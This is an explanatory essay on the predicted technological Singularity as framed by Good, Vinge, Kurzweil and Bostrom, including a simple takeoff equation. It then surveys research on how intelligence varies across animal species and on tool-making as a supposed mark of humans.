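# The Expected Singularity and the Kinds of Intelligence Machines Might Have

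## What the Singularity was expected to be

The Singularity, or technological singularity, is a predicted period in which machines surpass human intelligence and change becomes too fast or too strange for people to foresee. In mathematics and physics, a singularity is a point where the usual equations stop giving finite answers. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam applied the word to technology in 1958, when he recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about accelerating progress and "some essential singularity in the history of the race", past which human affairs as people know them could not continue. The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge thought von Neumann probably meant ordinary technical progress (*Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, 1993). Vinge used the word more narrowly, to mean the creation of minds greater than human ones.

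Most people who hear the word "Singularity" today picture a single machine that overtakes its makers and then redesigns itself, faster each time. This picture includes recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research and engineering that produces better AI systems. It also includes an intelligence explosion, the rapid growth in machine intelligence that would follow if each improvement made the next one come sooner.

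### The basic terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do, or learn to do, most of the cognitive tasks that people can. Definitions differ, so a forecast date means little without one. In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Bostrom (2014) required common sense and an effective ability to learn, reason and plan across many natural and abstract domains. The expert surveys he reported were about a machine that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median respondent gave such a machine a 10% chance of existing by 2022, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075. A program that did most jobs well but never learned anything new would meet the surveys' definition but arguably not Bostrom's.

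A superintelligence is an intellect that far outperforms humans in nearly every domain that matters. Narrow AI does one kind of task, such as playing chess or sorting mail. Bostrom judged in 2014 that essentially every system then in use was narrow.

Three more terms describe the AI of the 2020s. A language model is a neural network (a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers) that engineers train to predict text, and usually train further to follow instructions and solve problems. Reinforcement learning trains a system by giving its attempts a score, or reward, and adjusting its numbers to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, using software tools such as a web browser or a programming environment.

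### Good's argument of 1965

The argument behind the intelligence explosion comes from I. J. Good, a British statistician who worked with Alan Turing on code-breaking in the Second World War. He gave talks on the subject in 1962 and 1963 and published the result as *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). The core of it takes up one paragraph:

1. Suppose there is a machine that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Good called it ultraintelligent.
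2. Designing machines is one of those intellectual activities.
3. So the ultraintelligent machine can design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines can design better ones again, and human intelligence falls far behind. This is the "intelligence explosion".
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

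Good thought it curious that hardly anyone made this point outside science fiction, which, he added, is sometimes worth taking seriously.

Good's claim that machine design is an intellectual activity is hard to dispute, but his definition already contains his conclusion about design, since a machine that surpasses people at every intellectual activity also surpasses them at engineering. A chess computer far surpasses people at one intellectual activity but cannot design machines. The argument therefore has little bearing on a machine that is far better than people at some things and worse at others, and it gives no reason to expect that the first very capable machine will surpass people at everything.

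Good's argument also lacks a premise about how much each generation improves on the last. Suppose the first machine scores 100 on some measure of design ability, and its successors add 10 points, then 5, then 2.5, halving every time. Every generation builds a better one, as the argument requires, but no machine ever scores above 120. An explosion requires gains that do not shrink like this. The philosopher David Chalmers, who restated Good's reasoning as a chain of generations in *The Singularity*, later called the missing premise the proportionality thesis: an increase in a system's intelligence yields a proportionate increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design. Good had written that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but many people have since questioned it, as the AI theorist Yudkowsky (2013) remarked in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*.

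Good compared the machine with the cleverest individual, but building computers takes many people. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) estimated that developing one new chip took about 400 engineers and that a modern chip factory cost over $2 billion. A machine somewhat better than the best engineer might still design chips more slowly than the industry does, at least until there are many copies of it.

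Good was less definite about what the machine would be like. He expected the first one to contain vast artificial neural circuitry and thought it would probably have to be "ultraparallel", performing a great many operations at once. He wrote that people would probably build it in their own image, but that later machines would have ultraintelligent designers, whose principles he declined to guess. He thought it more probable than not that someone would build the machine within the twentieth century.

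### Vinge's four routes and thirty years

Vinge gave the idea its modern name and a new date at a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center co-sponsored in March 1993. He said that within thirty years people would have the technology to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. Because AI enthusiasts had already been making such predictions for thirty years, he gave specific dates, saying he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. The year 2030 is still four years away, though Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, says that the Singularity has already begun.

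Vinge listed four ways to get there:

- Engineers might develop computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- Large computer networks, together with their users, might "wake up" as one superhuman entity.
- Links between people and computers might become so close that the users themselves count as superhumanly intelligent.
- Biologists might find ways to improve the human brain.

Only the first of these resembles the popular picture. Vinge called the routes through networks and interfaces "intelligence amplification" and thought them probably much easier than pure AI, because they build on people, in whom evolution has already solved the hardest problems. He thought a person with a PhD and a good workstation could already get top marks on any written intelligence test. He recommended several projects, including chess tournaments open to teams of people and computers, and using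 the whole internet as a combined human and machine tool. He thought the internet project might bring on the Singularity before anything else.

He expected the change to be fast by analogy with evolution. Natural selection tests solutions in the world itself, one generation at a time. People can test them in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. He argued that machines running such tests faster still would be as far ahead of people as people are of natural selection. The analogy is suggestive for problems that can be solved by thinking, but faster thought saves less time when someone has to grow the crop or build the factory to learn the answer.

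Vinge also distinguished weak from strong superhumanity, which people tend to conflate when they talk about "superhuman" machines. Weak superhumanity is a human-equivalent mind running very fast, while strong superhumanity is a better kind of mind, which speed alone does not produce. He doubted that a dog's mind run at high speed would reach any human insight, even after a thousand years of a dog's experience.

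Vinge also described what would happen if his prediction failed. If single neurons compute far more than most people supposed, the hardware of 1992 might have been ten orders of magnitude less powerful than a brain. In that case hardware progress would begin to level off in the early 2000s, because nobody could automate the design work that further progress needed. Vinge, like Good, thought the outcome depended on whether machines could take over that work.

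### Kurzweil's merger

The inventor Ray Kurzweil brought the idea to a much larger public. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) defined the Singularity as a future period in which technological change is so rapid, and its impact so deep, that it transforms human life irreversibly. He used historical evidence to argue that technology improves exponentially, multiplying by a constant factor in each period, and that the pace of fundamental technical change doubles every decade.

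Kurzweil derived his timetable from those curves. In questions and answers on the book's website, he estimated that matching the functions of the brain takes about 10 quadrillion calculations per second, which he expected to cost around $1,000 by 2020. He expected the software to come from reverse-engineering the brain, and machines to have human-level intelligence by the end of the 2020s. He regarded this as a precursor to the Singularity itself, which would arrive when machine intelligence, with access to its own design, improved itself in ever shorter cycles that unaided people could not follow. He set the date at 2045 and predicted that the machine intelligence created that year would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence in 2005.

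The research group AI Impacts, in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, found it unclear why the great disruption would come only at a multiple of a billion, when the events Kurzweil predicted for the early 2030s would seem disruptive enough.

Unlike Good, Kurzweil describes an acceleration that does not need an intelligence explosion to start, since his curves were rising long before any machine could design another. Yudkowsky insists on keeping accelerating change and the intelligence explosion separate. He notes that the economist Robin Hanson modelled an economy of computer-emulated human brains that doubles in size within months, even though no mind in the model is smarter than a person.

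Kurzweil also differed in expecting the Singularity to complete a merger of human thinking with technology, rather than produce a separate race of machines. After that, he predicted, there would be no distinction between human and machine. His follow-up book, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, keeps that forecast and puts the merging of minds with AI within two decades.

### Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence

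By 2014 the word "singularity" had picked up so many meanings and utopian associations that Bostrom stopped using it. He wrote about the intelligence explosion and superintelligence instead, and asked in what ways an intellect can be superintelligent. *Superintelligence 5* (2014), an online reading group's guide to his chapter on that question, summarises his three answers.

A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster, so the outside world would seem very slow to it. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together, and it does best on tasks that divide into parts. Its builders can improve it by adding members or organising them better. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people in practice cannot do at all, much as people can do things that other animals cannot.

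The three forms suit different tasks. Someone who thinks ten times faster finds a fact on the internet in about a tenth of the time, while ten people searching side by side find it only a little sooner than one. Bostrom nevertheless held that each form could eventually build the others, so their indirect reach is the same. This extends Good's argument to three kinds of mind and, like Good's, assumes that a mind with any form of superintelligence can do the necessary engineering.

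Bostrom changed his mind, or at least his emphasis, when he included collectives. In 1998 he had allowed that a superintelligence might be an ensemble of networked computers, but he excluded companies and the scientific community, arguing that they are not intellects and do many things worse than a single brain. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community. The 2014 category still excludes existing institutions, but now because they don't perform well enough. *Collective superintelligence*, an entry by Leo and Pablo in the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki, defines the term as a collective system that vastly outperforms every current cognitive system across many very general domains.

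### The feedback as an equation

Bostrom also proposed a simple model of how fast a takeoff would go. The rate at which a system's intelligence grows equals the effort that goes into improving it, which he called optimisation power, divided by the system's resistance to improvement, which he called recalcitrance:

dI/dt = O/R

If the system works on itself, optimization power (O) rises with intelligence (I). In *Don't Fear the Reaper*, Benthall (2017) calculated that if O rises linearly with I and recalcitrance (R) stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If R also rises linearly with I, the growth rate approaches a constant and there is no explosion. Benthall noted that Bostrom does not mention that recalcitrance might increase with intelligence.

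A single equation covers the range of cases. Let O be proportional to I, and let R be proportional to I raised to some power b. Then

dI/dt = kI^a, where a = 1 − b.

The constant k sets the overall pace, and a sets the strength of the feedback. If I starts at 1 and k = 0.1, the solutions are I = (1 + kt/2)² for a = 0.5, I = e^(kt) for a = 1, and I = 1/(1 − kt) for a = 2.

| Time t | a = 0.5 | a = 1 | a = 2 |
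|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| 5 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 2.00 |
| 9 | 2.10 | 2.46 | 10.00 |
| 10 | 2.25 | 2.72 | no finite value |

With a = 0.5, growth still speeds up, but the system has not tripled by t = 10. With a = 2, it reaches infinity at t = 10. No physical machine can do this, so by then the equation has stopped describing anything real; Kurzweil, too, said that his growth rates stay finite. A value of 2 is also a strong assumption, because recalcitrance would have to fall as intelligence rises, so that every improvement makes the next one easier to find. In the first row, at t = 1, the three systems are within 1% of each other, so forecasters could hardly tell from early measurements which curve a real system was on.

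Nobody has measured *a*. Yudkowsky compared the uncertainty to that of the first nuclear reactor, where the outcome depended on how many new neutrons each neutron produced on average. Below one, the reaction dies away; slightly above one, it grows steadily; far above one, it is a bomb. For the pessimistic case, he cited the size of search problems. If performance rises only with the logarithm of effort, reinvesting the gains adds almost nothing. For example, 1,000 units of effort give a result of 6.91 (the natural logarithm of 1,000), and adding those 6.91 units to the original 1,000 still gives 6.91 to two decimal places. Chess programs behave somewhat like this, since exponential increases in computing power produce linear gains in playing strength. For the optimistic case, he cited human evolution, which did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from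 *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. Yudkowsky leaned towards an intelligence explosion but treated the question as open.

Benthall leaned the other way, partly because easy discoveries tend to come first. A physicist who commented on *Superintelligence 5* gave an example from graphene research. In the first prize-winning experiment, researchers placed a sheet of the material on a base and attached a few wires. Some years later, a publishable experiment required stacking flawless layers without letting them touch, then destroying the base underneath. This is one person's account of one field, and it doesn't consider how much improved tools might help. Benthall's other argument concerned prediction, which he took to be part of any intelligence. A system that improves its own algorithms soon reaches the limits of its hardware and data, and it can get more of either only by interacting with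 the outside world. This argument counts against a program that improves itself in a sealed box, but much less against one that can buy computers and run experiments.

In all these versions, the equation treats intelligence as one number. Benthall pointed out that Bostrom supplies no units for it. Suppose that skill at designing AI, D, and skill at dealing with people, S, are separate quantities. Then only D feeds back into its own growth. D could explode while S stayed the same, unless improvements in D carried over to S. The resulting system would be superhuman at engineering but fall well short of superintelligence.

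### Four assumptions in the popular picture

The picture of one machine that passes people and then redesigns itself depends on four assumptions.

The idea of the Singularity assumes that intelligence lies on one scale. Otherwise it makes no sense to speak of the moment when machines "pass" people, or to write a single I in the equation. The writer Kevin Kelly, among others, denies that such a scale exists.

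Intelligence is general, meaning that one capacity can solve many kinds of problems. Yudkowsky gives the example of bees, which build hives, and beavers, which build dams. A human engineer can look at both and design a dam with a honeycomb structure. If machine abilities are separate, as the bee's and the beaver's are, a great advance in one may not improve the others.

Good defined intelligence to include the ability to design better machines. Whether an actual system has this ability, and how much each generation can improve on the last, are questions of fact.

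The writers who developed the idea of the Singularity gave least support to the assumption that intelligence would gather in a single mind. Three of Vinge's four routes to superhuman intelligence involve people or networks, and he thought that even a strongly superhuman intelligence would probably be a "Society of Mind" with some very competent components, a phrase he took from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky. Kurzweil expected humans and machines to merge. Bostrom's book describes five paths to superintelligence, including brain-computer interfaces and better networks and organisations, and one of his three forms of superintelligence is collective by definition.

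## How intelligence varies between species: research from 1871 to 2026

Writers on superintelligence often explain it by comparing people with other animals. Vinge imagined a dog's mind running at high speed, and Bostrom's quality superintelligence would surpass human intelligence roughly as much as human intelligence surpasses that of other species. Such comparisons are based on the assumption that intelligence is one thing, that animals have different amounts of it, and that people have the most. Biologists and psychologists have argued about this since Darwin.

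### The ladder and the tree

In *The Descent of Man* (1871), Charles Darwin wrote that the mental difference between people and the higher animals, though great, is "one of degree and not of kind". He described animals that showed curiosity, memory and some power of reasoning, and he thought the gap between a lamprey and an ape was much wider than the gap between an ape and a person. Under his theory, natural selection builds on existing traits, so human reasoning would be hard to explain if no other animal could reason at all.

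Much of Darwin's evidence consisted of anecdotes, which are easy to over-interpret. In 1894 the psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan proposed a rule, now called Morgan's canon, that we should not credit an animal with a higher mental faculty if a lower one can explain what it did. His own dog, Tony, could open a garden gate by lifting the latch with his head. Morgan had watched him push his head through the railings in one place after another until he lifted the latch by accident, and then take weeks to do it reliably. A passer-by who saw only the result might have thought that Tony understood latches. *The evolution of general intelligence* (Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik, 2017) describes a more extreme case. A digging wasp appears to plan when she measures her hole before putting a larva and its prey inside, but if someone interrupts her she has to start the whole sequence again.

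Morgan's canon still ranks mental faculties as higher or lower, and psychologists went on ranking species in the same way. In 1969 William Hodos and C. B. G. Campbell criticised this habit in *Scala Naturae: Why There Is No Theory in Comparative Psychology*. The *scala naturae* was the old idea of a ladder of nature, with simple creatures on the lower rungs and people near the top. Researchers would test a fish, a rat, a cat and a monkey, then treat the scores as stages in the evolution of human intelligence, even though none of these species descends from another. The goldfish and human lineages split more than 400 million years ago, and both have been evolving ever since.

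This leaves open whether one living species can be more intelligent than another. Hodos and Campbell objected to inferring a ranking from how closely each species is related to people. A ranking has to be based on measurements of intelligence instead.

### Abilities shaped for one problem

An adaptive specialisation is a cognitive ability that natural selection has shaped for a problem a species faces. When the same problem comes up predictably over many generations, selection can favour a dedicated solution that is fast and reliable but usually does not transfer to other problems.

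Clark's nutcracker, a North American member of the crow family, buries tens of thousands of pine seeds each autumn and finds many of them months later. Deborah Olson and colleagues (1995) tested whether this ability reflects a good memory in general by comparing four related species that depend on stored food to different degrees. The nutcrackers were best at remembering locations but had no such advantage with colours.

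Desert ants of the genus *Cataglyphis* have a different specialisation, navigation. They forage alone on hot, open ground with few landmarks. An ant may wander for some time before it finds food, but then it runs home in a nearly straight line. It does this by path integration, adding up the distance and direction of every stretch of the journey so that it always has an estimate of where home is.

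Suppose an ant walks 30 m east and then 40 m north. With the nest at (0, 0), it is now at (30, 40), so the way home is (−30, −40). The distance is

√(30² + 40²) = √2,500 = 50 m,

and the direction is about 37° west of due south. Retracing its steps would take 70 m. For a winding route the ant needs the same sum over many short stretches:

way home = −(Σ d sin θ, Σ d cos θ),

where d is the length of a stretch and θ its compass heading, measured clockwise from north. The ant's nervous system need not do trigonometry with symbols. It only has to keep running totals, or something equivalent to them.

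To find its way back to the nest, a desert ant tracks direction using the sun and the pattern of polarised light in the sky, and distance using its steps. Matthias Wittlinger, Rüdiger Wehner and Harald Wolf (2006) let ants walk 10 m from the nest to some food, then changed the length of their legs. Ants on stilts made of pig bristle took longer strides and walked about 15 m back before looking for the nest. Ants with shortened legs started looking before they had gone 6 m.

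The method is precise, but it doesn't correct for movement the ant didn't make itself. If an experimenter carries the ant in the example 20 m east before releasing it, the ant runs the same 50 m in the same direction and begins searching 20 m east of its nest. The ant also can't use the arithmetic for anything else. An ability this specialized gives an animal no general advantage, and ranking species by navigation would produce a very different order from ranking them by how well they learn new tricks.

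### Macphail's challenge and the primates

If every species had only its own specialisations, there would be no general intelligence to compare. The psychologist Euan Macphail reached a different sceptical conclusion in *Brain and Intelligence in Vertebrates* (1982). After reviewing decades of learning experiments, he proposed the null hypothesis that non-human vertebrates do not differ in intelligence, either in amount or in kind. He thought language set humans apart.

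Macphail reasoned that a fish might fail a test that a monkey passes because the fish is less hungry, sees the test objects badly or cannot make the required movement. He called such factors contextual variables and held that researchers should rule them out before they attribute a failure to lower intelligence. This demand is fair, but nobody can test every contextual variable, so a defender of the null hypothesis never has to give it up. That defence becomes less plausible when one species beats another on many tests that differ in their objects, rewards and movements.

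Robert Deaner and colleagues looked for that pattern in a 2006 analysis of nine kinds of laboratory test on 24 groups of primates. The tests included using tools, getting around obstacles and learning to stop choosing an object that no longer brought a reward. According to Burkart and colleagues, one general factor correctly predicted 85% of the species rankings, and the great apes ranked highest. In 2007 the same team compared how well eight measures of brain size predicted this factor. The sizes of the whole brain and the neocortex (the layered outer part of a mammal's brain) predicted it well, but measures that corrected for body size did not.

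The second result was awkward for researchers who routinely made that correction, but Deaner did not think they should drop it entirely. In Grand Valley State University's *Bigger Is Smarter!* (2007), he said that large bodies probably need some extra nervous tissue, and noted that elephants and whales have larger brains than people.

*The evolution of primate general and cultural intelligence* (Reader, Hager and Laland, 2011) compared primate species using published observations instead of test scores. This avoided an objection that a sceptic in Macphail's tradition could still raise, that apes score higher than lemurs because they are calmer around experimenters or have better hands. The researchers searched over 4,000 articles from a 75-year period for reports of primates inventing new behaviour, learning from others, using tools or extracting hidden food, and added an existing collection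 of reports of deception. They also corrected for the larger number of reports on well-studied species.

Across 62 species, the five rates tended to rise and fall together, with correlations between 0.51 and 0.74, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Reader and colleagues then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of several measures that captures as much of their variation as possible. One component accounted for over 65% of the variation. All five rates contributed strongly to it, from deception at 0.74 to tool use at 0.88. In a further analysis, the size of a species' social groups contributed almost nothing, which counts against the view that primate intelligence is purely an adaptation to social life.

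This is good evidence that some primates are more flexible than others across several areas of life. It is weaker evidence for one underlying ability, because using tools and extracting hidden food often occur together. The researchers removed most cases that fitted two categories, but could not remove bias in which behaviours primatologists notice and publish.

The results also support Hodos and Campbell. Apes scored highest on average, as they would if intelligence followed a ladder. But monkeys should then also have outscored prosimians such as lemurs, and Reader and colleagues found no significant difference between Old World monkeys, New World monkeys and prosimians. High scores appeared separately in at least four lines: great apes, baboons, macaques and capuchins. Capuchins, which are New World monkeys, are more distantly related to people than many species that scored below them.

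### Apes and toddlers

Comparing people with apes is difficult because human adults have had decades of schooling and practice. Esther Herrmann and colleagues (2007) therefore compared 105 children of about two and a half with 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans on 16 tasks. Some tasks concerned the physical world, such as tracking a hidden reward, comparing quantities or choosing a suitable tool. Others were social, such as following someone's gaze or learning a solution by watching a demonstration.

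On the physical tasks, the children and the chimpanzees both got roughly 68% right, and the orangutans did somewhat worse. On the social tasks, the children got about 74% right, and both ape species got about half that. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that people are born with special skills for learning from others, and that these skills later give them access to their culture's knowledge of the physical world.

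The primatologist Christophe Boesch objected that the comparison was unequal because the children dealt with members of their own species and the apes did not. This difference matters most in the social tasks. It makes the size of the social gap hard to interpret, but it does not explain why children and chimpanzees did about equally well on the physical tasks. If people had more general intelligence than chimpanzees from the start, the children should have done better on both kinds of task. However, two-year-olds are still developing, so a general advantage could also appear later.

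### Self-control in apes, crows and songbirds

The largest direct comparison of species measured one modest skill, the ability to hold back an obvious but useless action. Evan MacLean and colleagues (2014) tested 567 animals from 36 species on two tasks. In the cylinder task, an animal learned to take food from the open end of an opaque tube, then had to do the same with a transparent tube instead of reaching straight for the visible food. In the A-not-B task, an animal repeatedly found food in one place, then had to look in another after watching someone move it there. Species with larger brains did better, and absolute brain size predicted scores better than brain size relative to body size.

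*The comparative science of "self-control"* (2015) praised the size of the project but denied that it revealed much about how self-control evolved. Psychologists usually use the term for giving up a small reward now for a larger one later, which demands more than avoiding a transparent wall. Parrots, for example, are among the best animals at waiting for a larger reward, but they did so badly on the cylinder task that *Are parrots poor at motor self-regulation or is the cylinder task poor at measuring it?* (2017) questioned both the birds' ability and the test.

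MacLean's sample contained few birds. Kabadayi, Taylor, von Bayern and colleagues (2016), in *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation*, gave the cylinder task to three species in the crow family, including the New Caledonian crow, known for making tools. All three did about as well as great apes, although a raven's brain weighs about 15 grams and a chimpanzee's nearly 400. Chappell (2016) pointed out in *Bird brains* that brain size predicted the scores when Kabadayi and colleagues compared birds with other birds, but not when they compared birds with primates. *High level of self-control ability in a small passerine bird* (2018) reported an exception among birds, a small songbird with a high score.

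Part of the explanation may be that weight is a poor measure of a brain's capacity. Seweryn Olkowicz and colleagues (2016) counted brain cells and found that crows and parrots have such densely packed neurons that their forebrains contain as many neurons as the forebrains of some monkeys with much larger brains.

*Self-control has a social role in primates, but not in other mammals or birds*, a 2025 reanalysis of MacLean's data, reported that only monkeys and apes did better than chance on the A-not-B task. But the test for birds included only three species and the test for prosimians only six, too few to detect anything but a large effect. The finding also doesn't cover the cylinder task, which is the one on which corvids matched great apes.

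Simone Pika and colleagues (2020) adapted Herrmann's tasks for eight hand-raised ravens. By four months old, the ravens performed much like Herrmann's apes on physical and social tasks, but not on spatial ones. The sample was small and unusual, but Pothos and Widdows (2025), in *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences*, also cite recent evidence that corvids solve problems about as well as chimpanzees.

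Crows and apes evolved similar abilities independently, which biologists call convergence. Their last common ancestor lived more than 300 million years ago, and the forebrains of birds are laid out differently from the layered neocortex of mammals. Flexible problem-solving therefore does not depend on one brain design. This makes it more plausible that a machine could have it too, but two evolved examples are weak evidence of how similar a machine's mind would be to a crow's or an ape's.

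### A general factor within one species

The primate studies compared species averages. Researchers also ask whether individuals within a species who do well on one kind of test tend to do well on others, as people do. They usually summarize this pattern statistically with *g*, the general factor of intelligence, which typically accounts for about 40% of the variation in people's scores on a set of tests.

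Burkart and colleagues reviewed similar studies of other animals. The evidence was strongest for mice, in which a general factor usually accounted for 30% to 40% of the variation. Mice that scored high on basic learning tasks also did better on reasoning tests, and training their working memory (the ability to hold information in mind while using it) raised their general scores. These findings suggest the factor reflects more than boldness or good eyesight.

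The evidence for apes was less clear. When Herrmann and colleagues reanalysed their chimpanzee and child data in 2010, they found two or three separate factors and no *g* in either group. William Hopkins and colleagues (2014) gave 99 chimpanzees 13 tasks from much the same set and found a general factor. They attributed about half of the variation in this factor to genetic differences. The choice of statistics explains some of the disagreement. Many researchers rotate their factors, which means redefining them so that each test belongs mainly to one factor. Rotation tends to hide a general factor that the unrotated analysis shows.

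A percentage of variation can also make a general factor look stronger than it is. If there are n tests and each pair has the same correlation r, the first component accounts for a share of

(1 + (n − 1)r) / n.

Even five completely unrelated tests give a first component with a share of 20%, because each test is a fifth of the total.

| Average correlation between tests | Share with 5 tests | Share with 10 tests |
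|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 10% |
| 0.185 | 35% | 27% |
| 0.60 | 68% | 64% |

The bottom row is close to the correlations that Reader and colleagues found between primate species. The middle row uses the average from *How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals?* (2020), in which Poirier, Kozlovsky and colleagues set aside the components and combined 555 correlations between pairs of cognitive measures. The average was 0.185 (95% confidence interval 0.087 to 0.287), which they called relatively weak support for general intelligence in animals. The square of that correlation is about 0.03, so an animal's score on one test accounts for about 3% of the variation in scores on another. With five tests, a correlation that low is still enough to produce a general factor as large as researchers report for mice.

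The true relationship could be stronger, because animals' scores are unreliable. *The repeatability of cognitive performance* (2018), another meta-analysis, estimated how consistently individual animals differ when researchers test them again. On a scale from 0 to 1, the averages ranged from 0.15 to 0.28. If two tests depended on exactly the same ability but each had a repeatability of 0.28, random variation would limit the expected correlation between them to √(0.28 × 0.28) = 0.28. With a repeatability of 0.15, it would be 0.15. Poirier's average of 0.185 lies between these two figures, so it does not show that the general factor is weak. This comparison does not establish that the factor is strong, though, because the two meta-analyses used different sets of studies and many researchers average over several trials to get steadier scores.

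Other problems push the correlation up. *General cognitive performance declines with female age and is negatively related to fledging success in a wild bird* (2022) noted that several tests may all depend on the same simple process, such as learning to associate a colour with food. General health might have a similar effect. However, Mélisande Aellen and colleagues (2021) found no general factor in a cleaner fish known for its sophisticated social behaviour, and if good health alone produced *g*, it should have appeared in the fish too. Flaim and Blaisdell (2024), in *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)*, found a general pattern in pigeons. *Age-related effects on a hierarchical structure of canine cognition* (2024) found a common factor in dogs but cautioned that it was so far only a statistical construct.

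Even a strong *g* would not measure how general any one animal's mind is. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (2021) points out that *g* is a property of the group that researchers test. A hundred identical animals that could each solve every problem would have no *g*, because their scores would not differ, while a hundred pocket calculators with batteries in varying condition would have a strong one.

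### Whether intelligence is adaptation

Some people avoid the disputes about tests by defining intelligence as adaptation to an environment. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (Chen, 2026) lists environmental adaptation among six leading definitions and cites the psychologist Robert Sternberg, who holds that all intelligent behaviour contributes in some way to biological adaptation. Even if this is true, it does not follow that everything that contributes to adaptation is intelligent.

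Bacteria are the obvious counterexample to defining intelligence as adaptation. When a population becomes resistant to an antibiotic, it has adapted very well, but no bacterium has worked anything out. Those that happened to carry a useful mutation survived and multiplied. Chen borrows a test from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who held that a scientific definition may differ from the everyday idea but should still apply in most of the cases where people already use the word. A definition that ranks bacteria near the top fails this test. Pothos and Widdows make a similar point about pigeons, which can find their way home from over 100 km away. People do not call an individual pigeon intelligent for this, because nearly every pigeon can do it.

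A defender of the definition could reply that it refers to how an individual adjusts during its own lifetime, which is much closer to what biologists measure. Burkart and colleagues describe animal intelligence as acquiring knowledge from experience and using it in familiar and new situations, including to solve new problems. But that reading defines intelligence by learning and flexibility, and whether these help an animal to survive or reproduce becomes a separate question. The evidence so far is mixed. *Cognitive performance is linked to survival in free-living African striped mice* (2023) reports a connection with survival. In the 2022 study of wild birds, females with higher general scores raised fewer chicks to the point of leaving the nest. Two small studies of bowerbirds disagreed about whether males with higher scores mate more often.

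A trait that helps an individual may also harm its species. In *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, Klotz (2026) argues that nobody has shown general intelligence to be a good long-term strategy. Birds with relatively large brains die at lower rates, but mammals with larger brains face a greater risk of extinction because they have longer pregnancies and smaller litters. The animals that survived the extinction of the large dinosaurs 66 million years ago tended to have small bodies and varied diets, and palaeontologists do not list intelligence among the traits that helped them. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 300,000 years, compared with 450 million for horseshoe crabs, and can already destroy itself with nuclear weapons.

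The last comparison is misleading because it compares one species with a group of related species. It would be fairer to compare the horseshoe crabs with the primates or the mammals. Some geologists also think that cyanobacteria, another of Klotz's examples of durability, nearly froze the planet when they first filled the air with oxygen. That would count against his claim that no other biological strategy seems to endanger the species that has it. But he is right to draw the narrower conclusion that 300,000 years is too short a record to show that general intelligence helps a species to last. For the same reason, the success of *Homo sapiens* so far is poor evidence that evolution tends towards humanlike minds.

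### How special and general abilities fit together

Evolutionary psychologists have often treated specialised and general abilities as rival accounts of the mind. A purely general mind would have serious practical problems, because it would have to decide which of countless sights and sounds matter and then choose among an enormous number of possible responses, often while a predator was hunting it. Specialised mechanisms solve these problems in the situations in which they evolved, but not in new ones.

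Burkart and colleagues argue that animals, like people, have both inborn biases and a general ability to learn. The biases can direct attention without fixing the response, as when a hungry animal notices small red objects that might be berries. Young animals also narrow the options by watching their mothers and copying successful adults. They then use their general ability to learn whatever these biases and examples don't provide.

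Practice can also turn a general ability into something that looks specialised. Chimpanzees from communities that use tools automatically see a stick as a possible tool, while genetically similar chimpanzees from other communities do not. Burkart and colleagues call such a skill a secondary module, which an animal learns with effort but then uses quickly and without thought. Speed and ease therefore do not prove that an ability evolved for its present use. A better clue is whether the ability varies between groups with similar genes but different experience.

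On this account, a nutcracker's memory for places can be far better than its general ability would predict, and a chimpanzee can have both general ability and skills found only in its own community. General ability seems to explain a modest share of the differences between individuals in most species tested, and a larger share of the differences between species as distinct as lemurs and apes. A single score could summarise general ability, but it would leave out the nutcracker's memory and the ant's sense of direction.

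## Tool-making as the mark of human intelligence: research from 1949 to 2026

Good's argument depends on one ability, designing machines. Long before Good, many scientists thought that a simpler version of this ability, making tools, separated people from animals. Colonel A. Lane Fox, president of the Anthropological Institute, told the Royal Institution in 1875 that the idea of man as a tool-making animal was "clear, defined, and unassailable". The Jane Goodall Institute's *How Jane Changed Science Forever* quotes the speech, in which he granted that apes threw sticks and cracked nuts with stones but saw no evidence that they ever chose particular shapes for particular uses.

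The anthropologist Kenneth Oakley made tool-making a working definition of humans in *Man the Tool-Maker* (1949), a short book for the British Museum (Natural History). In *The Earliest Tool-makers* (1956), he mentioned alternatives such as the talking animal and the religious animal, and judged that the tool-maker was probably the most satisfactory definition for science. He wanted a definition for a practical reason, since people who study fossils have to decide which ones count as human. Speech leaves no direct trace in the ground, but stone tools can last for millions of years. The definition assumed that the tools followed a regular pattern, so a stone someone had broken by chance would not count.

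On 6 November 1960, Jane Goodall watched two male chimpanzees at a termite mound in what is now Tanzania. One pushed a piece of straw into the mound, drew it out coated with termites and picked them off with his lips. She also saw chimpanzees strip the leaves from a stem before using it, which counts as making a tool because it alters the object to suit the job. In the Jane Goodall Institute's *How a Woman Changed the Definition of Man*, Goodall recalls hearing since her schooldays that the best definition of a human being was man the tool-maker. Her mentor, the palaeoanthropologist Louis Leakey, replied to news of her observations, "Now we must redefine tool, redefine Man, or accept chimpanzees as humans" (quoted in the Jane Goodall Institute's *Leakey and Goodall*).

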